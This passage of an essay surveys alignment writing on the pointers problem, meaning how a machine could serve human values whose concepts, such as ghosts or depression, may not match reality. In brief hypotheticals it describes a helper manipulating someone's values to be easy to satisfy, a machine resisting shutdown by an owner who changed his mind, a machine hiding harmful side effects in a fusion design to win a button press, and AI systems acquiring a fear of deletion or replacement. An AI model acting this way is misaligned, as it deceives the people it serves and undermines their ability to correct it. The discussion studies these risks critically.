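In the bowing example, the ghost's pleasure is not a natural latent. The graveyard looks the same from both ends whether or not the ghost is pleased, so one cannot tell from either view. If the two states are equally likely, one bit of uncertainty remains. The villager then has no guarantee of a translation, and knowing this is more informative than the half-and-half answer from φ.

But a variable that fails the conditions may still stand for something real. Failure means that some model with the same predictions would leave the variable's value open, though other such models might not. Nobody has heard from the friend who went missing ten years ago, so her old neighbours cannot tell from anything they observe whether she is happy. Her happiness therefore fails the redundancy condition, as the ghost's does, even though she may be happy somewhere.

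## Helping someone who values what you do not believe in

The missing woman's old neighbours could hire a detective to find out how she is, and the detective would understand the request. But suppose the second villager, while still a believer, asks a helper to keep the ghosts happy, and the helper thinks there are no ghosts. It would be dishonest for the helper to light some incense and report success, but doing nothing would leave the villager without help. Wentworth wrote *The Pointers Problem* with such helpers in mind, mainly machines that act on someone's behalf.

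### What the helper has to find out

A natural way for a machine to learn what someone wants is to show them pictures of several possible worlds and ask which they prefer. Wentworth imagines that in one world, a genocide is happening in a remote country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If the pictures include a news broadcast showing mass graves, the person ranks that world low. The machine may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

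The person wanted the killings not to happen, but the machine has learned what makes a world look good to that person. Asking the person to rank the machine's possible actions instead may not work well either, because people can't foresee all the consequences of an action and their world models may be wrong. Some actions may not even fit into those models. For example, a medieval farmer could hardly give an informed opinion on genetic engineering.

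So the helper has to look past the person's estimates to the latent variables being estimated. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, the latent variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another agent's world model, and what "correspond" means. To the person, these variables feel like pointers to real things.

Wentworth argues that without a solution, we can't say what it would mean for a machine to learn someone's values, because we don't know what those values take as input. The machine would be like a program meant to learn to search text without access to any text. In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual obstacle to building machines that do what people want.

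Biases make it hard to infer a person's values from their behaviour, but even a perfectly rational person's choices would not reveal everything they value. Most of us care about the happiness of people we will never meet, but nothing we do affects them, so our choices don't show how much we care. We also don't need to work out how much we care. If someone's utility is f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃), and a decision affects only X₃, they can choose correctly without thinking about the other two terms. A powerful machine might be able to affect all three, and helping the person would then depend on how they weigh things they have never had to compare.

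Feedback can also be missing afterwards. In a review of his own essay, Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system. We would be upset if they left our names off, but we might never find out.

### Two world models

To choose an act, the helper has to multiply probabilities by utilities, and Wentworth describes a dilemma over which world model to use. If the helper takes both the probabilities and the utilities from the villager's model, the calculation works, but the predictions may be bad. If it takes the probabilities from its own model, the predictions are better, but they are about outcomes without ghosts, for which the villager's utility function may be undefined.

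Another review published with the essay points out that this closely resembles the problem de Blanc described, except that the two models belong to different agents. The reviewer therefore thinks the question is important but not very new. One practical difference is that the person with the old model is still there, so the helper can ask questions and the person can object.

If the helper shares the villager's mistaken belief in ghosts, the harm it could do depends on how much power it has. A villager with one bowl of rice can waste only that bowl, but a machine in charge of the harvest could leave all of it at the graves if it gave the ghosts' happiness enough weight. One reader of the essay thought the mistake wouldn't matter, since the machine would waste some time and energy on things that don't exist, just as people already do. This is reassuring if the helper is only about as powerful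 as the villager.

Another reader suggested doing whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real. Demski replied that this suits only someone who would keep believing in ghosts regardless of the evidence. Most people who believe in ghosts could change their minds, and might then not be grateful that a helper had spent years burning incense to please them.

### Depression as one condition or many

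In 2021 Demski published a follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, which separates several difficulties that readers had treated as one. His main example is depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce each other. For example, a person who sleeps badly is too tired to see friends, becomes lonely and then sleeps worse. But we talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as sleeplessness, tiredness and low mood.

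A mind might invent the hidden condition because it gives a simpler account of how the symptoms are related. Demski compares two diagrams of five related variables. Linking every variable to every other takes ten links, while linking each one to a sixth, hidden variable that accounts for all the connections takes only five. With twenty symptoms, it would be 190 links against 20. The hidden variable is therefore useful for prediction, whether or not it stands for anything. But someone who believes the condition is real has accepted an extra fact about the world, and may start to care about that fact.

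Demski then imagines people who can't follow the network of symptoms but want to get rid of depression. A machine understands every link in the network but has no variable for depression. How can it help them?

A machine could try to convince people that depression has been cured, but this is not what they want. It could adopt their model, but it would then give up the knowledge that made it useful. Suppose that in their model, helping a patient sleep treats only a symptom and has a 0.1 chance of ending the depression, while a drug has a 0.3 chance. In the machine's more accurate model, better sleep has a 0.6 chance of breaking the whole cycle. A machine that used the people's model would prescribe the drug.

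Wentworth suggested a third approach in an earlier essay, *Alignment as Translation*. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, the more AI systems know, the more their usefulness depends on how well we can tell them what to do, which is hard mainly because their concepts may be very different from ours. The machine would therefore look for the most faithful translation of "depression" into its own terms, then pursue the translated goal.

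Demski thinks this is close to the right answer, but he has two objections. One is that even the best available translation may be bad. Suppose one treatment restores a patient's sleep but not their mood, and another restores their mood but not their sleep. In the people's model, sleep and mood improve together when the depression lifts. They may never have considered which treatment would leave the patient less depressed, so whoever chooses a translation has to decide this for them.

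In such cases Demski would like the machine to "gracefully fail" instead of acting on the best translation it can find. He would also like this to follow from how we define the machine's goal, without a separate rule for emergencies. De Blanc's method instead always produces some translation, even when this means valuing smoke in place of a pleased ghost.

His other objection is that the people who want help may have no reason to ask for a translation at all.

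### Trusting someone else's estimate

The people see a machine that says it is reducing depression. They can't understand its model, but they can watch what it does and form an opinion about whether it is working. They can also study how its designers built it to judge whether it is likely to deceive them.

This lets them set a condition in their own terms. According to their own model, the machine's estimate of how depressed someone is should correlate robustly with how depressed that person really is. Agreement between the machine's estimate and theirs wouldn't be enough, because the machine could achieve that by misleading them.

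People can believe that someone else meets this condition better than they do. Demski asks us to imagine a psychiatrist who has also studied philosophy, has a doctorate in research psychology, and has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most of us would trust her judgment of how depressed a friend is over our own, even if we couldn't follow her theory and even if it didn't treat depression as a single condition.

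Demski proposes that a machine should pursue people's values using models that those people judge to be good at tracking what they care about. He accepts that this makes accuracy partly subjective. If what they care about doesn't exist, no measurement can settle which model tracks it best, so people have to decide what counts as a better model.

Smoke fails this condition. A believer may agree that smoke over the graveyard usually means a pleased ghost, but would not expect smoke from a burning rubbish heap to please anyone. If the helper started making smoke in the easiest way, the believer would expect the correlation to break down. A villager who has stopped believing in ghosts thinks there is no ghostly happiness to track, so no estimate meets the condition. The helper then has no translated goal to pursue, which looks like the graceful failure Demski wanted.

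The condition is less reassuring when people trust the wrong expert. If the believer trusts the village medium to know how the ghosts feel, the helper should apparently use the medium's estimates. Demski could answer that the believer would trust someone else after learning more about mediums, but then the proposal depends on which beliefs we let the helper correct first.

The review that compared Wentworth with de Blanc raises a related puzzle. If the helper uses the beliefs the person held before the evidence came in, the person has good reason to rely on it. But the person may already act almost as well as those beliefs allow, so how can the helper do better? The reviewer answers that the helper can make different observations and take different actions, including running calculations on a computer. Similarly, a doctor who shared all our opinions could still help us if she had a blood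 test.

The reviewer also sketches a mathematical version, in which the person's values refer to a fixed but loosely specified model of the world. Every more detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its own states to the states of the loose model. The value of a detailed state *s* is then:

U(s) = U_loose(ι(s))

This resembles the rule *m* that the coin-collecting robot lacked, except that here every hypothesis must come with its own translation. The person can learn a lot about the world while their values stay defined. But the loose model must allow for what they learn, including that there are no ghosts, or it will have the same fault as de Blanc's method.

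Demski also considers helping without agreement about hidden variables. The helper could follow a course of action that people expect to have good results, whatever either side thinks depression is. This avoids the translation, but it brings back Wentworth's worry that people asked to rank actions may not be able to predict the results.

People already face this choice when they talk to each other. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* discusses how to help an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls. We could explain that souls aren't really what the altruist cares about and start explaining theories of welfare and moral status, but they might walk away within thirty seconds. Or we could answer "yes" or "no" according to the concern behind the question, and gradually move the conversation towards things that exist. The short answer is more likely to help the animals, but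 it could mislead if the altruist decided that animals with souls need baptism more than food.

### Three versions of the ancestral ghosts

Demski thinks the ghost example in Wentworth's essay confused some readers because it leaves out why it would be a problem if ghosts don't exist. He works through three versions of the example.

In the simplest case, someone wants ghosts to be happy, but ghosts do not exist. The helper has no ghosts to make happy, so there seems to be nothing to do.

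Demski then considers a version of the example in which the ghosts matter more. The person and almost everyone they know try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in terms of what the ancestors would want. Learning that there are no ghosts would be a serious matter for them, but it need not be a problem for the helper. The person's mind may already determine how they would react to the news, although they would never mention this when explaining their values to a stranger. A helper that understood the person well enough could predict the reaction and act on it.

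In the last version, the person doesn't trust that reaction. They know they would eventually find something to believe and do, but they can't be confident now that it would be good. Suppose the helper correctly predicts that, a year after they stop believing in ghosts, the person will see nothing wrong with lying. In the previous version, the helper could treat this as what the person values in a world without ghosts. Here, the person would object that this might only be an effect of the shock. They would want to know what they would conclude if they were wiser and had thought carefully about it.

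Demski lists three ways in which the person might react:

- They might drop the explanations about ghosts and otherwise keep their values as they were, so that lying and murdering relatives would still be wrong.
- They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts. They would still enjoy physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but would no longer care much about truth, life, family or diligence.
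- They might keep some of these values and drop others, by asking what they would have come to value anyway and where the belief in ghosts had distorted their values.

Suppose the person's family has also refused for generations to let anyone marry into a neighbouring family, because the two families' ancestors quarrelled. Someone who reacted in the first way might go on forbidding the marriages. Someone who reacted in the second way would allow them, but might also start lying to the neighbours. Someone who reacted in the third way, which resembles rewinding, could allow the marriages and stay honest, but this takes the most thought, and the person may not know how to do it. Demski concludes that the person needs philosophical help, and considers this the core of the difficulty.

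### How much depends on the ghosts

One reader of Demski's post doubted that learning there are no ghosts would do so much damage to a person's values. This reader thinks of values as many separate influences on a person's decisions, formed in different situations. After the person learns that there are no ghosts, the few influences that involve ghosts change or stop having any effect. The rest, such as the urge to protect one's family, never depended on ghosts and stay the same. We could invent a mind in which almost everything depends on one variable, but the reader didn't find that possibility very worrying.

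This objection is probably right about most people. A father who says he protects his children because the ancestors command it would very likely protect them anyway. The reasons people give strangers for a value are often not the reasons they keep it. But the objection is weaker for rules that people find burdensome, such as telling the truth when it harms their own interests. If someone kept such a rule mainly because of the ancestors, affection may not be enough to sustain it once they stop believing.

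Demski's worry extends beyond ghosts. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, he said the main concern is that a very accurate model of the world might contain almost none of the things we value. A machine could predict everything well using concepts quite unlike ours, and its model might leave out families as well as ghosts. His questioner replied that tables and happiness don't have to be basic for us to want more of them, so the machine should work out our concepts, improve them in ways we would endorse, and use those. Demski agreed, but said many people had resisted the idea of giving a machine human concepts when its own were better.

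Another reader thought that Demski had no need to make the ghosts so important, because even a small habit such as lighting incense leaves a helper wondering what the person would want instead. On this reader's view, people's values are rarely precise enough to simply look up, so we usually have to think about how someone would want us to interpret them.

### Learning how people want to handle such losses

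When he first commented on Wentworth's essay, Demski argued that designers shouldn't impose a general method for matching one world model to another. People have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and a machine should learn from them how to respond. In particular, it should learn how they think people ought to respond, which may differ from what they actually do. A villager who has just learned that the ghosts don't exist might take to drink or attack the person who told him, without believing that this was a good response. The machine could ask people who lost a belief long ago which parts of their reaction they now regret.

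Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle ghosts, but was more hopeful than Demski about matching world models. He expected a general method to work in most cases and to report an error in the rest, rather than return a wrong answer. So they disagree mainly about whether such a method exists. If it does, it can't rely on a bad fit to detect its failures, because of cases like the smoke.

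A helper that is still learning what someone values can also change it. If its goal is to satisfy the villager's values, whatever they turn out to be, it has a reason to make them easy to satisfy. It might persuade the villager that they had only ever wanted smoke. Demski discusses two ways to remove this incentive:

- The helper could serve only the values that the person has at the present moment. It would gain nothing by changing them, but its goal would shift whenever the person's did.
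- The helper could serve the values that the person had when they switched it on. This is more stable, but a machine that a believer had switched on might go on serving the ghosts, and even stop the villager from turning it off after they had changed their mind. Demski notes that, if the machine worked properly, it would do this only if the earlier believer would have approved.

He also mentions a proposal, probably from Armstrong, that the machine should leave any manipulative influence on people out of its calculations. But he doesn't know how to tell which influences are manipulative. Telling the villager the truth about ghosts will also change what they want, and presumably we don't want to forbid that.

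### Machines that understand what people say

A capable machine will know what English words mean, and could work out what a wiser version of the speaker would want them to refer to. One critic asked why this doesn't solve the pointers problem. Wentworth replied that the machine also has to act on what it understands. Suppose its designers trained it to get a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion power generator design. The machine may know exactly what the person has in mind and still supply a design whose side effects no one will notice until after the person presses the button.

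The critic thought this mixed up two problems. An alien might come to understand human happiness as well as we do and still not care about it. A child who believes in ghosts poses a different problem, because we may care very much about what the child wants and still have nothing to give. The distinction seems right, because even a machine that understands "ghost" perfectly and sincerely wants to help faces the same problem as the villager's helper.

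Work in 2026 has concentrated on concepts that stand for something real. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) cites Wentworth's point that some of the things we value may not exist, and proposes a set of examples for testing the mathematics of natural latents. The set includes balls in general, one particular ball, oranges, a container of gas, dogs, monogamy and consciousness. The plan is to start with concepts that "bind" to physical reality, meaning that they help an agent make good predictions about new cases, and to take up vaguer ones later. The author invited nominations but expected to discard them because there was already so much work to do. Yudkowsky suggested adding unicorns, magic, miracles and sin, and another reader suggested gods, as things that people know they disagree about.

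*The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*, a survey from August 2026, lists the pointers problem under learning people's values. It separates this from the problem of whether a machine can keep track of whom or what those values apply to when its way of representing the world changes. The survey found little research on this second problem, though its author says that relevant work may exist under other names or that the classification may be wrong.

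## When a rescue is faithful and when it is arbitrary

*Normative extrapolated volition* covers the theory that what is right depends on what we would want if we knew more and thought longer. In one example, a friend asks you to bring some orange juice from the refrigerator, and you find only lemonade. You imagine what your friend would ask for after looking in the refrigerator, and you bring the lemonade. Arbital also presents the case as a question about whether you should bring lemonade.

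That depends on why your friend wanted juice. If your friend is thirsty, lemonade or water will do. If they have diabetes and low blood sugar, sugary lemonade will do but water won't. If they are baking an orange cake, the marmalade on the next shelf may be better than either drink. If they are comparing brands of orange juice, nothing in this refrigerator will do.

Juice is usually a means to something else, so the lemonade replaces one means with another. The second villager had no further aim, but may still have cared about ghosts in a particular way, perhaps as beings who could be lonely. This could make one replacement better than another. A rescue is faithful to the extent that the new object has what the person cared about in the old one, and arbitrary to the extent that nothing about the person favours this object over others. Several criteria might help us judge this, but each gives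 the wrong answer in some cases.

### The same role

We could ask whether the new object plays the same role in the new model as the old object did in the old one. De Blanc's method for matching two models makes this question precise, and it suits an example in the same paper. An agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. If some quantity in the new model rises when the agent turns on the heater, and affects the thermometer as temperature did, the agent can regulate that quantity instead.

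But the criterion also lets smoke replace a pleased ghost, and it can reject an object that still exists. In the old astronomy, the Sun moves and the Earth stands still, while in the new one the Earth goes round the Sun. Someone who loved the Sun shouldn't switch to loving the Earth because the Earth is the one that moves in the new theory.

We also need to know which of an object's many relations to other things matter. Pärnpuu imagines someone in the Middle Ages building a machine to eradicate disease and giving it a model in which witches cause disease. The machine kills witches until it finds that this doesn't affect the amount of disease. Pärnpuu finds it hard to imagine how one would justify moving from witches to bacteria. The machine's purpose makes the move easy, because bacteria do cause disease. But a person who hated witches for their malice would have no reason to hate bacteria,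 which have no malice.

### The features that mattered

This suggests asking whether the new object has the features that made the person value the old one. That test rules out smoke, which can't be happy, and explains why lemonade is good enough for a thirsty friend but not for one who is comparing juices.

However, people don't always value a thing as a collection of features. A widower who loved his wife for her wit and kindness may meet a stranger who is just as witty and kind. He may come to love the stranger too, but he hasn't got his wife back.

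People can also be wrong about the features. A girl might say that she loves her dog because it understands every word she says. When she learns that it doesn't, she can reasonably go on loving it. If we took her explanation literally, we would have to tell her that the dog she loved does not exist.

### Familiar judgments

Another sign of a good rescue is that ordinary judgments stay the same. For example, people who learn what warmth consists of still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. *Normative extrapolated volition* applies this to morality. Whatever rightness turns out to be, it should still be better, other things being equal, for people to be happy than in severe pain. We have good reason to distrust a theory that implies the opposite.

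But some familiar judgments ought to change. Imagine a count who believes nobles deserve their privileges because their blood is different from that of peasants. When a doctor shows him that it isn't, he decides that nobles deserve their privileges because of their surnames. All his judgments about who should bow to whom stay the same, but only because he has found a new excuse for them.

The criterion can also count against a good change. An angler who cares about animals' pain but has always assumed that fish feel none might learn that they do. If she extends her concern to fish, she will have to think very differently about fishing, but she will be more faithful to what she cared about than if she goes on fishing as before.

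### Having always known the facts

Arbital recommends imagining that the person had grown up knowing the truth. Warmth does well on this test, but smoke does badly because a villager who never believed in ghosts would have no reason to care about smoke over a graveyard.

The criterion does worse when a mistake has led to something valuable. Suppose a mother learns, when her daughter is ten, that the hospital swapped two babies. If she had known at the time, she would have taken the other baby home and loved that one. But her ten years with her daughter give her a reason to love this child, even though they began with an error, so it doesn't follow that she should now transfer her love to a girl she has never met.

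A different upbringing would also have given people values that have nothing to do with the lost object. If the second villager had never heard of ghosts, they might have become devoted to chess. That doesn't mean they should now feel about chess as they once felt about ghosts.

### Endorsement on reflection

The mother might think it over and decide that she has room in her life for both girls. It seems natural to let her judgment settle the matter, and more generally to ask whether a person endorses a change on reflection.

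*Normative extrapolated volition* gives two examples of how reflection can improve a person's aims. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations. Someone else campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness. If they could see all their emotions at work, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and might change their mind.

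Not everything that changes a person's mind counts as reflection, though. The article mentions rotating spiral patterns that might effectively hack a human brain, and a pill that makes you want to kill people. On its account, the pill wouldn't make killing right, because "right" refers to what you would conclude from your actual state of mind, not from the state the pill would put you in. The reflection should also include only arguments you would accept as valid, not just any that would change your mind.

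This deals with the pill, but it gives the person's starting point a lot of authority. A devout woman may be unable to imagine losing her faith, and may think the unbeliever she could become would have no right to speak for her. She would then reject every replacement for God in advance, even a concern for her neighbours that she might later consider the best part of her religion. If she refuses the change beforehand and approves of it afterwards, we still have to decide which answer counts.

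### When several candidates do equally well

Sometimes there is only one sensible way to extend a concept. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong's example is a car painted a slightly different colour from the cars a machine already recognises. It is obviously still a car. He contrasts this with extreme changes of ontology, where it can be very unclear what to do.

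Even a small change can leave the answer open. *how toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* describes a machine that makes diamonds and has only ever encountered carbon-12, the ordinary form of carbon. Its training examples show that carbon-12 diamonds are good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad. The machine then obtains some carbon-13, which is slightly heavier. At least two utility functions fit its training:

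- U₁ gives 1 to a diamond made of any kind of carbon and 0 to everything else.
- U₂ gives 1 to a diamond made of carbon-12 and 0 to everything else.

The two functions agree on every example the machine has seen, so the examples give no reason to prefer either. A programmer could write a method that always picks one, but this would add an assumption. De Blanc suggests that a designer might give utilities for only some states of a model and have the agent generalise to the rest. The agent would have the same problem whenever two generalisations fit the given utilities equally well.

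More information about the goal may help. If the machine makes diamonds for wedding rings, carbon-13 will probably do. If it also values beauty, it could accept carbon-13, but if it is obsessed with purity, it might refuse. The machine or its designer may also have preferences about how its preferences should extend to new cases. The post therefore recommends working out how we would want a machine to handle such changes, instead of looking for a formula that applies to every agent.

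An equally good rival, however, is not reason enough to reject a rescue. The mother needn't stop loving either girl just because both have a claim. A rescue can also be arbitrary even when it has no rival. In the model whose only states were smoke and clear air, smoke was the single best match for a pleased ghost.

*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, describes a case where every candidate seems wrong. A programmer who thinks in terms of Newton's physics builds a powerful AI that cares only about people who exist at present. The programmer then dies, so nobody can correct the machine. Later, people from Earth settle in distant galaxies, and the machine models the universe using relativity.

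In Newton's physics, the whole universe shares one present moment. In relativity, which distant events are happening "now" depends on how the observer is moving. For an observer moving towards a place at an everyday speed *v*, the present moment at that place is later than it is for an observer at rest by about:

shift = v × D / c²

Here *D* is the distance to the place and *c* is the speed of light. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. If one copy of the machine is at rest and another passes it towards Andromeda at 30 kilometres per second, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, then the moving copy is travelling at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light and the shift is 250 years. The moving copy would count people in Andromeda as existing up to 250 years before the other copy did, although the two agreed on all the facts. Even the Earth's rotation could move distant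 people in and out of moral relevance.

The machine could resolve its confusion in several ways:

- It could use its own state of motion to define the present, which is the closest match to the original rule.
- It could adopt a standard definition of the present, much as people on Earth use a standard time.
- It could count only people whose births it could in principle already have observed.
- It could count everyone except those whose births it could still influence.
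- It could count everyone equally, whenever they are born.
- It could work out what the programmer had hoped to achieve with the rule, and guess what he would have chosen instead.

The author would prefer the last option if the programmer would have abandoned the rule after learning about relativity, but stipulates that the programmer would have had good reasons to choose something else. The post shows that every option is somewhat counterintuitive, but not that any of them is wrong. The option that most resembles the old rule also has the strangest results, which is a further reason not to rely on resemblance alone.

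Wentworth and Lorell credit the philosopher Quine with popularizing the point that models can make the same predictions but differ internally. They also cite evidence that minds tend to arrive at similar concepts in practice. People understand each other's words, and researchers have successfully merged different neural networks. This evidence gives us some confidence that two people mean the same thing by "diamond", but they could still disagree about whether a carbon-13 diamond is as good as an ordinary one.

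### Dai's case for nihilism

In the essay about the coin-collecting robot, Dai suggested that the search for a good translation might fail completely. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they will only accept a translation that follows from some principle. But evolution put together our everyday model of the world haphazardly, and there may be no sufficiently principled way to translate values from it into physics. If other approaches to moral philosophy also fail, despair would be a legitimate response and not just a confusion. Dai saw no guarantee that people could do much better than the robot, which crashed.

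Dai thought others had dismissed this possibility too quickly, but the essay did not try to prove it. One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions, not too few. If we require only that the robot still collects coins in its old surroundings, a great many utility functions for the new model will qualify. Further requirements will eliminate some, but the reader saw no reason to expect them to eliminate them all, unless we require the translation to be the only possible one.

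The reply doesn't remove Dai's worry, because a choice among many equally good solutions is arbitrary in one sense. But it weakens the step from arbitrariness to nihilism. A robot that stopped valuing anything would leave coins under a sofa, though it had always collected them before, so nihilism fits its old values worse than the other solutions do. Similarly, parents choose a child's name from many equally good ones without concluding that the child should have no name.

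The argument is less comforting for the second villager, whose old value doesn't require any particular behaviour in a world without ghosts. Giving up that value may fit as well as adopting any replacement. The villager still has other values, so this is far from nihilism.

Another reader became depressed after losing the belief that the universe has meaning. After about two weeks, the reader concluded that people care about things simply because that is how people are made, and found this good enough. The story suggests that some people can live happily without a principled translation, though it doesn't show that one exists.

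### Keeping the surroundings ordinary

We can sometimes avoid choosing a translation. The machine that cares only about people who exist now has a serious problem in Andromeda but hardly any on Earth. Between opposite sides of the Earth, the same speed of 30 kilometres per second shifts the present by only about four millionths of a second. The candidates would therefore hardly ever disagree about anyone on this planet, apart from the proposal to count people whatever their time of birth and the guess about the programmer's wishes.

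In a forum discussion of everyday concepts that don't match reality, one participant proposed that a powerful AI should give people surroundings that are good and mostly normal, where most of their values would go on working without a rescue. The participant reasoned that human abilities, from instincts to philosophy, arose in a particular kind of environment, and that there is no unique way to extend them to every possible environment. People already reach very different conclusions about strange situations.

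This is sensible advice about situations we can choose not to create. Dai worried about what would happen to our concept of a person if there were huge numbers of copies of one person, and one answer is not to make the copies. But staying with what is normal could mean giving up something very good, and people would disagree about which changes are abnormal. Such problems can also arise in ordinary surroundings, as they did for the second villager, who lived next to an ordinary graveyard. Someone would have had to hide the truth about ghosts to spare the villager a crisis.

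### Whether real values survive by definition

In 2022 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave a reason to expect that few human values would survive a move to much more sophisticated models of the world. He thinks our values developed from rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which were themselves only rough guides to passing on our genes. Rules of thumb often rely on messy concepts, so they are hard to keep caring about once we understand them deeply. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may realise that every decision made under uncertainty is a kind of bet.

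One reader didn't find this example convincing. Buying groceries involves little risk and a moderate reward, so a person can coherently approve of it while disapproving of gambling. Finding a broad category that includes both doesn't show that the narrower category was confused.

Another reader argued that changes of ontology don't harm real values. When someone loses faith in God, the reader expected one of three things to be true. The person may value faith so much for its own sake that they refuse to give it up. They may really have valued something that went with faith, such as a sense of purpose, which they can now pursue directly. Or they may have valued having true beliefs, and thought belief in God was one of them. The reader then suggested that values might even be defined as whatever survives such changes.

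The definition makes the claim safe but uninformative. If a wish disappears along with a false belief, we can always say it was never a real value, but we couldn't have used the definition beforehand to tell which wishes were real. The second villager may have gone hungry for years to feed the ghosts. If the wish then fades, it seems more accurate to say the villager lost a value than that they never had it.

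The reader also compared a former believer to a child who comes home expecting a cake that his mother was too busy to bake. The child still likes cake, and might bake one himself. Similarly, a former believer could still value a being like God if there were one. A critic objected that cake is good whether or not this one exists, whereas many believers think other things are good only because God exists.

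The critic also imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and learns that no being in its universe can have any. The reader accepted that the universe would then be worthless to the robot. On this view, the robot still has its value but has nothing left to pursue. So a value can be perfectly stable in this sense and still need a rescue.

A third participant thought that people could go on caring about a god they know to be absent from the physical world, just as mathematicians study infinite numbers too large to correspond to anything physical. This might satisfy someone who loved contemplating God, but probably not someone who wanted God to answer prayers.

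### Human ideas of self in AI systems

It can be a mistake to transfer a value at all, even when several things could inherit it. In *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, Kulveit (2025) warns against building human assumptions about the self into AI systems. The title refers to filling the reachable universe with minds based on a mistaken picture of what they are.

A person has one body and usually one continuous stream of memories, so we rarely have to ask which is the self. With a language model, "I" could refer to its current reply, the whole conversation, the model's weights (the numbers set by training), or a series of related models. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers train models on five conceptions of the self, called Weights, Instance, Family, Goal and Preference, to study whether changing what a model states about itself also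 changes how it behaves. Each conception specifies what counts as the same self, what it would survive and what would end it. A model that identifies with its weights might regard their deletion as death, while one that identifies with its family might regard a newer model as a continuation of itself.

If we applied the rule of rescue by default, we would look for whatever in an AI system corresponds to a human self and transfer our attitudes about selves to it. Kulveit thinks this could do harm because AI systems adapt to what people expect of them. People treat a system as a separate individual that fears its own end, and it learns to act like one. Records of its behaviour then enter the training data of later systems. Eventually these systems might have something like a human self, along with an unnecessary fear of being replaced.

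This danger differs from that of attaching a value to smoke, because caring about smoke doesn't give it feelings, whereas the mistaken translation here could help make itself true. Asking the systems whether they endorsed the translation would be little help, since a system that had learned to fear deletion might well agree that deletion is like death.

Readers raised some good objections. One pointed out that language models learn from human writing, so they have only human concepts to work with. Kulveit wrote the post with the AI model Claude Opus 4. This reader thought its advice about letting go of the self sounded like familiar Buddhist ideas, not a report from an alien mind. Kulveit acknowledges the paradox of using human language and Buddhist references for this purpose. Another reader expected future systems with lasting memories and goals to think of themselves as persistent individuals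 because that is what they will be. Kulveit accepts that any agent probably develops some sense of self, but doubts it has to closely resemble a human one.

The warning gives us a reason to look at the new object before transferring our feelings to it, particularly when those feelings may change what the object becomes. It doesn't refute the rule in Arbital, which other considerations can override. The rule is also meant for someone who already has a value and is in danger of losing it, and a mind that had never feared its own end would have no such value to rescue.

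### Four rescues compared

The table applies the six criteria to four possible rescues. The one for divine command theory makes the head of the believer's church the new source of right and wrong. People who explained honesty and family loyalty by what their ancestors' ghosts want could turn to what those ancestors wanted when alive. By comparing the two models, a computer could check the criteria that smoke meets most easily, which are having the same role and having no equal rival, but we have to know something about the person to see what is wrong with smoke.

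| Criterion | Warmth → moving particles | Divine command → head of the church | Ancestral ghosts → the ancestors' wishes in life | Pleased ghost → smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the same role | Yes | Partly, by giving commands | Mostly, as a guide to conduct | Yes, in the two-state model |
| Has the valued features | Yes | No, since the leader isn't all-knowing | Partly, but nobody is left to please | No, since smoke has no feelings |
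| Leaves ordinary judgments the same | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, including bans based on old quarrels | Only while all smoke comes from incense |
| Person would have valued it anyway | Yes | Probably not | Quite possibly | No |
| Person endorses it on reflection | Probably | Probably not | Depends on the person | No |
| Has no equal rival | Yes, unless chili counts as warm | No, there are other religious leaders | No, living relatives are another candidate | Yes, in the two-state model |
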